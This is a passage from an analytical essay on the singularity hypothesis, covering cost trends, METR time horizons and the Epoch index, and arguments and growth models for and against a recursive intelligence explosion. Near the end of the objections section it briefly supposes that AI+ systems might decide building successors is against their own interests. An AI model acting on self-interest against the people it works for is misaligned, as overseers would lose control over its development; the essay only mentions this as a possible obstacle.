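Yet the rules give different predictions for what would happen if production growth changed. Under Moore's law, costs would keep falling at the same rate. Under Wright's law, costs fall as people make more of the product, so the technology would improve more slowly if its market stopped growing. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of irregular production to settle this. The gap is important for the Singularity because Kurzweil presents the trend as almost independent of particular decisions, whereas under Wright's law it depends on people continuing to buy the product.

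Forecasts of this kind also become imprecise quite soon. Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modeled 53 technologies, each as a steady trend with random shocks that add up over time. Costs tended to fall exponentially, but at very different rates. Even beer has been getting cheaper exponentially, so an exponential trend alone is little evidence of where a technology is heading.

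These collections probably overstate the progress of technology as a whole. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, which exist mainly for products that sold well. They also measured only cost, and other qualities can stop improving.

The cruising speed of passenger aircraft is the standard example of a trend that levelled off. The DC-3 of 1936 flew at about 300 kilometres an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. If speed had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners would now fly at about 27,000 kilometres an hour, almost fast enough to orbit the Earth. Instead they fly at about the speed of the 707. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was noisy and expensive to run, and no other supersonic airliner replaced it. Kurzweil claimed that his law holds for all technology, yet here the next S-curve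 began and did not continue. He could answer that the law works best for information technologies.

### The complexity brake

Cheap computing may also fail to produce intelligence. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made this objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*MIT Technology Review*, October 2011). They pointed out that the law of accelerating returns generalises from past trends, which can end. They also argued that machines with human abilities would need new software as well as fast hardware, and that writing that software would require a scientific understanding of how people think.

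They expected research on the brain to run into a "complexity brake". The further scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more elaborate their theories become. Progress would therefore slow as understanding grew, the reverse of accelerating returns.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later. He wrote that the combined effect of many inventions can be predictable even though each one is not, just as a gas has a steady pressure though its molecules move at random. He also thought that Allen and Greaves exaggerated the brain's complexity. He estimated that the part of the human genome that specifies the brain comes to about 25 million bytes after compression, less than many computer programs. He concluded that the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections must consist largely of repeated patterns.

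The gas analogy is weak because a gas contains an enormous number of molecules that move almost independently, while major inventions are few and depend on one another. The genome argument does limit how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but short instructions can be very hard to work out, and a newborn's brain still has years of learning ahead of it.

Today's AI systems came mainly from training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. This required much less understanding of human thought than Allen and Greaves supposed, and it did not involve scanning brains, which Kurzweil had called the most compelling way to master "the software of intelligence". The complexity brake therefore did not stop AI where Allen and Greaves expected, though it may still slow AI research if each advance takes more effort than the last.

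### How fast AI is improving

Part of AI's recent progress comes from using more computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says the price of computing usually falls about 30 per cent a year, so the same money buys about 1.4 times as much each year. Most of the rest, roughly a threefold increase every year, must have come from higher spending. At that pace, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost over $6 trillion in eight years, so the growth in computing power has to slow well before then unless chips improve much faster.

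The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen faster still. In 2025 Epoch found that it dropped between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on which test defined the level. But the best available model does not necessarily get cheaper. Todd reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, cost about five times as much as earlier ones.

The most influential data series on AI ability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length predicted success well. METR's post about the research, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete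 Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the models of the time completed almost every task that took people less than four minutes and hardly any that took more than four hours.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50 per cent but only one hour at 80 per cent.

The doubling time has also changed. METR first estimated it at about seven months for the years since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates using much longer tasks. It puts the horizon of the best models at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's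 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 10 if every 3.6 months, and 17 if every 89 days.

Recent models usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and measured progress is slower when they can't. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without this reasoning on 43 sets of questions and found a time horizon of only about three minutes, which had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Much of the faster growth on METR's tasks may therefore come from models working longer, with more written reasoning and more tools, and less from what they can work out in one go.

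### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures and finding the task length at which it would succeed 50 per cent of the time. This works well only if the test set has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. As models improved, they passed most of the long tasks, leaving too few to show where they began to fail. The longest task in the set used in early 2026 took about 30 hours, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. A few lucky or unlucky attempts could move the result by many hours. Earlier estimates also had wide margins. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent range from under 2 hours to over 20.

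Longer tasks help, but paying several experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive, so researchers have to estimate how long some of them take humans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the times for the new long tasks as estimates. If those estimates were off by a factor of two, the horizon would shift by one doubling, which is several months of apparent progress.

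The time horizon could also reach infinity without any singularity. Todd reports that many people expect it to grow super-exponentially, because a system that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months too. If a model became as reliable as human experts at tasks of every length, there would be no task length at which it failed half the time, so its horizon would be infinite even though it had only matched people. A reader of Todd's article doubted that success on shorter projects carries over to longer ones, since a junior programmer who can handle projects of several weeks cannot necessarily lead one that takes years.

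### A straight line and an exponential from the same progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 sets of test questions into one score, rises in roughly a straight line, although Epoch thinks the line became steeper in early 2024. It has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. METR's time horizons rise exponentially. The two series are almost the same series on different scales, so the difference in shape is not evidence for different kinds of progress.

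The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80 per cent horizon went with a gain of about five index points. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year amounts to 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points a year amounts to one every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's own figures. The index works much like a chess rating, in which a fixed lead in points means fixed odds of winning, so adding points corresponds to multiplying the horizon.

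Neither scale is more correct than the other. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A higher score normally means a better model, but nobody can say whether going from 140 to 150 points is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. People can still ask whether a series has departed from its past trend, but the question of whether AI ability "really" grows exponentially has no answer until someone specifies what they are counting.

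A single new model is rarely enough to settle even the narrower question. Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index. Todd thought that chance, catching up with rivals and an unusually large training run were more likely explanations than a feedback loop, though METR later found signs of a faster pace inside the company.

Revenue, which Todd prefers because it is hard to fake, can also mislead. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies he counted grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Even if both companies grew at steady rates, their combined revenue would look super-exponential because the faster-growing company would make up an increasing share of it.

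### From an exponential measure to everyday life

Nordhaus estimated that between 1900 and 2005 the computing power available per hour of work rose from about a thousandth of what a person can do by hand to a trillion times that ability. He did not think people's welfare had risen as much, because people used calculations for less valuable purposes as they became cheaper, and because computers made up a small part of the economy. Computers, software and office equipment were 0.1 per cent of the capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000, so the same rate of improvement counted for about 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945.

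Productivity figures fit this account. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* reports that the number of transistors per chip grew by 34 per cent a year between 1971 and 2000, and that productivity in the American economy grew at roughly a hundredth of that rate. According to Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity*, economists were puzzled that productivity growth slowed after 1973 and stayed low for about two decades while computers spread through the economy.

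In some fields, exponentially growing effort produces only steady gains because of the nature of the problem. Meteorologists have extended the range of useful weather forecasts by about one day per decade, while their computers became many times faster each decade. Small errors in the starting data grow exponentially as a forecast runs forward, so each additional day requires far better data and much more calculation.

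With AI the gap is harder to measure. METR warned from the start that it was unclear how longer time horizons would translate into effects on the world. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people nevertheless often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. Naam calculates that on real research work inside the companies, models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because task length is measured by how long people take, and specialists who know a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR uses as its standard. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

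Messier work probably accounts for much of the rest. Programs can check the results of most coding tasks, so models are easy to train and test on them. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

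AI may speed up research much more in the future even if its effect so far has been small. If a research project has ten steps and AI can do nine of them, a person still has to do the tenth, and the project takes at least as long as that step. Once AI can do the tenth as well, the whole project can run at machine speed, even if that last advance added only a point or two to an index of AI capability.

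## The argument that intelligence would improve itself without limit

Trends in computing and AI are not direct tests of I. J. Good's claim, because people did most of the research behind them. Good presented the intelligence explosion as following almost by definition, but some steps in his argument need evidence.

### Good's argument in steps

Good needed only a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

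1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, until machines had left human intelligence far behind.

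Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 follows unless people happened to build the best possible machine at the first attempt. Step 5 does not follow, because the premises compare the machine with people, and the designer of the third machine is another machine. To continue the series, Good needs the further premise that more intelligent machines are better designers. Even with that premise, each machine might improve on the last by an ever smaller margin.

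### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers supplied the missing premises. In his terms, "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

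"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Whether the second premise holds depends on how the intelligence is created. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain exactly would have the same drawback. Machine learning is different because researchers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the second premise looks stronger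 now than it did in 2010.

The third premise, which asserts the intelligence explosion, rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such generations, intelligence is over a hundred times its starting level. Chalmers suggested a hundredfold increase as one possible standard for AI++.

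He also described how the thesis might fail. A 10 per cent gain might lead to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this with constant gains and with gains that shrink more gradually (10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of 10 per cent). Intelligence starts at 1 in each case.

| Generation | Every gain 10 per cent | Each gain half the last | Gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent… |
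|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

When each gain is half the last, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, although every machine is better than the one before. In the last column, intelligence has no upper limit but takes more than 600 generations to double. So "without limit" and "explosion" are separate claims, and Good's argument establishes neither unless something close to proportionality is true.

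Chalmers pointed out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. This makes the thesis easier to believe, but it is then a factual claim about particular machines, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

### Reasons to expect large gains

As evidence, Chalmers noted that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is doubtful that his machines had any design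 ability. Those criticisms seem right, so the example gives the thesis little support.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made a more substantial case. He asked how much further improvement a system gets when it puts an improvement back into its own design, and he returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The number rose this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same factor, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the same way, an AI system that had to wait for new chip factories would improve far more slowly than one that could rewrite its own code, even if each round brought the same gain.

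Yudkowsky's main evidence that the return is high comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that improving intelligence did not get much harder at each stage. Natural selection worked by blind trial and error and did not get better at improving brains as brains improved. An AI system that redesigned itself would get better at it, so its progress should speed up if the difficulty rose at a similar rate. People have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

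Yudkowsky called the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified" and listed several ways it might mislead. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, which would hide diminishing returns. Problems that are hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, or the reverse. And no one exists to observe the planets where intelligence was too hard to evolve. The fossil record also ends at the human level, so it can't show whether progress gets much harder just beyond it. Yudkowsky answered that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply at that point. This is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that it does, but it isn't evidence that difficulty would keep rising slowly through another hundredfold increase.

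The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Thorstad analyses in detail:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Once a system does its own research, its optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and hyperbolic if recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. In Bostrom's example of hyperbolic growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures hold if human effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months and the machine's own effort starts out equal to the human effort.

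Bostrom used the history of computing to support the claim that resistance falls, supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad found two mistakes in this argument. The research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. And the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

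The rise in effort weakens Bostrom's model less than Thorstad suggests. What rose was the effort needed to double the number of transistors, whereas Bostrom defines resistance as the effort needed to add one unit. A doubling in 2014 added over a million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, so resistance per transistor fell more than fifty-thousandfold despite the extra effort. The serious mistake is treating transistors as a measure of intelligence. Without that assumption, the history of chips does not show whether resistance to greater intelligence has risen or fallen.

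Machines also have two advantages that don't depend on proportionality. A neuron needs at least a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, while a processor performs billions of operations a second. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, so a year of human thought would take it about 32 seconds. Engineers can also copy a trained program with everything it has learned, while every newborn child has to learn from scratch. Chalmers concluded that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce at least some effects of an explosion, a weaker claim that is much easier to defend than the proportionality thesis.

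### Objections to any explosion at all

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, rejected the idea in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular body, environment and culture. Children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human abilities, and he thought that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve no more than a clever person. He concluded that improving the brain alone could not raise intelligence without limit. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He granted that a mind needs some experience, but argued that it may not need much, or take decades to get it. Machines can also read what human culture has written down.

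Chollet also argued from the "no free lunch" theorem that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. But that average includes worlds without any pattern, where seeing a coin land heads a thousand times in a row wouldn't help you predict the next toss. The real world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed the theorem as trivial in this context, and Chollet's objection seems to fail, because the same reasoning would imply that people can't be more capable than chimpanzees.

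Chollet's best point is that a machine could outdo every AI researcher individually and still design worse machines than all of them together. Good compared his machine with any single person, but thousands of researchers work on AI, supported by libraries, computers and chip factories. Chollet concluded that a superhuman AI system could no more build its own successor than one person could, and that civilisation as a whole would go on improving AI, as it does now.

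In reply, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. He also cited a chess match in which the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people coordinating their moves online. In his view, people combine their abilities badly because speech is slow. Games are a favourable example, though, because a program can play itself millions of times under exact rules, and most sciences offer nothing similar. A better answer to Chollet is that if one machine can do a researcher's work, many copies of it can form a research community. His objection therefore implies that machines would have to outdo a whole field rather than one person, but it doesn't show that they can't.

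Computational complexity might also prevent an explosion. For many problems, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the problem's size, so each small improvement in the answer requires many times more computing. Yudkowsky himself described the extreme case, in which returns grow only as the logarithm of effort. Suppose a million units of work produce an improvement of 6 units, the base-10 logarithm of a million. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the total improvement only to about 6.000003, so the loop stops almost at once. His evidence from evolution counts against so steep a decline up to the human level. A machine also rarely needs a perfect solution, and a good approximation may take far less computing. But nobody has shown that designing better minds is one of the easier problems.

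Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. If it is a label for many different skills, "twice as intelligent" may mean nothing. Chalmers replied that the argument works with any single ability that makes its holder better at building systems with the same ability. Programming is a candidate, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better still. Other abilities would improve along with programming only to the extent that they depend on it, or that good programmers can build systems that have them. Chalmers thought this more plausible for science than for happiness. His reply answers the objection, but the intelligence explosion might then be narrow and leave some human skills untouched.

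### Objections to its size or speed

Chollet also claimed that science makes roughly linear progress, although each discovery provides tools for the next. Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history, but he attributed the linear pace mostly to human bureaucracies, which he would not expect inside a single machine. He gave no evidence for this explanation in his reply. Another explanation is that the remaining discoveries are harder.

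Thorstad relies on that explanation, comparing research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are deeper and warier. A better angler catches more, but the pond still empties, so machines would face the same decline as people. Even a mild decline, repeated over many rounds of self-improvement, would greatly slow progress.

The best reply is that research can get harder without getting slower. If each round makes the next one twice as hard but also makes the machines three times as productive, every round takes two-thirds as long as the one before. Rounds get longer if difficulty triples while productivity only doubles. Thorstad's analogy does not establish which grows faster, so that has to be measured. He accepts that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge,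 but he objects to the claim that growth would continue over many orders of magnitude.

Bottlenecks set another limit. In Thorstad's example, if nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and one-tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories could easily be the slow part. Even so, a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of work into a year. Yudkowsky replied that an intelligent agent, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways round an obstacle, and would start by improving its code because that takes less time than building a factory. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but ran experiments on ordinary computers, might still make progress 50 times faster.

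Chalmers grants that physics rules out a literally unlimited intelligence explosion. Thorstad adds that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more densely makes overheating harder to avoid. Energy and materials are also finite. But such limits can be very high. Yudkowsky compares them to the heat of a supernova, which is finite but still far too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone nearby.

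The AI researcher Toby Walsh accepted that machines might become more intelligent than people but doubted that runaway growth would follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) took the Singularity to mean exponential growth in intelligence on some reasonable scale. He argued that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks. The example shows that speed alone can't replace every kind of ability, but *AGI Safety Literature Review* replies that machines may also gain better ways of representing problems. Speed also helps more when a mind can already do the work. A dog does no AI research and would still do none if it thought faster, whereas a program that matched a good researcher would produce much more if it ran faster.

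Walsh also questioned why the human level should be a threshold, since it is special mainly to humans. Yudkowsky's and Chalmers's arguments don't depend on that threshold. Yudkowsky thought an explosion could begin well below Good's ultraintelligence, and Chalmers allowed that a system far below human level overall might start one if it was good enough at design. An explosion depends on whether machines can carry on AI research without people, which could happen before or after they match people at everything else. Walsh's point therefore affects when an explosion might start but doesn't show that one is impossible.

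He also argued that growth which looks exponential on one scale may look ordinary on another, as it does with METR's time horizons and the Epoch index. Thorstad draws a stronger conclusion from the similar observation that in chess, Go, protein folding and other fields, exponentially more computing has brought at best linear gains in performance. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so linear gains in ratings do not prove that ability is growing slowly. Chalmers had conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. A better test is how long the next improvement takes. If each generation of machines designs its successor in less time, and the gains remain large enough to matter, research is accelerating whichever scale is used to measure intelligence.

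Most of these objections allow for an explosion of limited size. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) reviews Walsh's six arguments and reaches similar conclusions, but considers a singularity more likely than he did. The more recent *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* responds to philosophers who criticise the idea in the light of large language models. It concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but defends the possibility of self-improvement changing AI abilities enough in a short time to matter for safety. This position seems a better reading of the arguments than either certainty of an explosion or Chollet's outright denial.

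Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will. People might refuse to build AI+, or AI+ systems might decide that creating successors was against their interests. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the American military academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States would probably not try to prevent the development of AI+, since doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

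## What the equations require for an explosion

In Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion, AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so the doublings of chip speed take two years, then one, then half a year, and all of them are over within four years. The original model in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was more detailed. He assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years through the work of human computer scientists, and that money could buy machines to join them. He used two equations:

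dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

The size of the research community, counting people and machines, is c, and computing power per dollar is x. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on machines, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human research community at the starting price. In the second equation, x grows at a percentage rate proportional to c, and the constant 0.173 makes x double every four years while c stays at 1.

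The community becomes infinite on a definite date for any positive amount of spending, R. The wait is about four and a half years if R is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1, and a little over 21 years if it is 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff considered infinity "a bit high" and expected at least hundredfold growth instead. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weakest part was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper.

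That assumption is strong because it means every doubling requires the same amount of research. This is wrong for chips, where the research effort behind Moore's law has risen eighteenfold since 1971, so a realistic model has to account for research getting harder.

### When AI supplies the researchers

The economist Charles Jones published a growth model in 1995 that does this. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, several recent models of self-improving AI start from its central equation:

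dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 1.41 times as much. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is also 0.5, the same number of researchers achieve only half the percentage growth once technology is four times as advanced.

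With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, technology's percentage growth rate keeps falling. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate. Davidson uses this calculation to explain steady modern growth, in which income rises exponentially only because the research workforce does.

AI changes the model because better technology can supply more researchers. Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power an AI system needs to do a given amount of work, and let C be the computing power available for research. The amount of research labour is then C × A. Putting this in place of L gives:

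dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation used throughout, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when r > 1, that is, when λ > β. For this to happen, the extra researchers that a better algorithm provides must add more to research output than increasing difficulty takes away.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take 5.8 years, and efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. Swapping the two values gives an r of 0.8, and each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the last. Ten doublings take 20 years and the eleventh takes four, though efficiency still has no upper limit.

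Progress can still be fast in the second case, because companies can also buy more computers. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, efficiency eventually grows about twice as fast as computing power. If computing power rose by 10 per cent a year, efficiency growth would settle at around 20 per cent a year. Automated research could therefore keep progress exponential for as long as the supply of computers grew, without causing an explosion.

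Ord points out that the equation describes a rapidly growing number of equally good researchers, which he calls a labour explosion, rather than an *intelligence* explosion. AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so he regards the result as something of a lower bound. But nobody has a comparable equation for intelligence itself, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it.

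*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate step. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI produces more research. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the product of the elasticities round the loop, plus the direct effect of existing knowledge (1 − β), exceeds 1.

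Weakening a single effect can prevent an explosion. In the explosive example above, the direct effect is 0.6 and research rises by 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent of capability. If 1 per cent better algorithms raised capability by only 0.5 per cent, the total would be 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.9, and growth would slow down. Cunningham and colleagues add that elasticities can change over time, so even a real acceleration may be temporary.

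### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When growth follows dA/dt = k × A^r, anything faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this is a result of using a power of A. He replaces it with a general function, f(A), which gives the speed of progress at each level of capability. Climbing a small step at level A takes the size of the step divided by f(A). Adding up the times for all steps from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives:

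t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the level of technology, A, grows at rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity. There is a finite-time singularity if this time is finite and progress never stops on the way. Starting from A = 1, the time is exactly 1 unit for f(A) = A² and infinite for f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth.

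The case f(A) = A × log A lies between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. The percentage growth rate, log A, rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential, but A is finite at every date. If A starts at 2.7, it is about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and over 500 million after three. The number of digits grows exponentially.

Ord suggests how this could happen. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, then progress is proportional to A × log A. He later found that Kurzweil had made the same suggestion in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil preferred this equation because it avoids a singularity. He doubted that a finite world could produce unlimited knowledge or computation.

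Equations of this kind occupy a narrow range, and even slightly diminishing returns would push growth out of it. The exception would matter little on that basis alone, but it becomes much more important once the model accounts for how long each improvement takes to have an effect.

### Improvement comes in rounds

A growth equation like Jones's assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, but an AI company has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before that model can help develop its successor. Ord compares this with a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel between them. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

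If growth is continuous and follows dA/dt = A², a quantity A that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the gain instead arrives at the end of each unit and equals the square of A at the start of that unit, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over 3 million in five rounds. This is still extremely fast, but A remains finite after any finite number of rounds because each round adds a finite amount.

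A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which means that the rounds have to get shorter. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*. Writing T_n for the generation time of round n, and ΔA_n for the improvement it brings, his Singularity Theorem is:

A(t) has a singularity if and only if Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n = ∞

For an explosion, all the rounds of improvement together must take a finite time, and all the improvements together must exceed every limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. Meeting one easily does not make up for failing the other.

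In one example, improvement is unlimited but the rounds do not shorten fast enough to produce a singularity. The first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after the first round, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth it has 620 digits. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no finite sum, so only a finite number of rounds can be completed by any given time, about 12,000 in the first ten years.

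Conversely, there is no explosion if the rounds shorten quickly but the improvements shrink too fast. Suppose successive rounds take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, and add 10 points of capability, then 5, then 2.5 and so on. Infinitely many rounds would finish within two years, but capability would never rise by more than 20 points in total.

Both conditions are surprisingly easy to meet. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years instead of 1/n, all the rounds together take about 101 years. Even if round n adds only 1/n of a point, capability becomes infinite by then, because those small additions also have no finite sum. This process has a singularity even though it improves far more slowly per round than the one that produced a 620-digit number in four rounds, which has none.

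Solomonoff's four-year example meets both conditions, since each round is half as long as the one before and speed doubles each time. Moravec found that much slower growth in speed would be enough. If the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first and their rounds are shorter by the same factor, all the rounds together take only 1.64 times as long as the first. If the machines are only n times as fast, there is no singularity.

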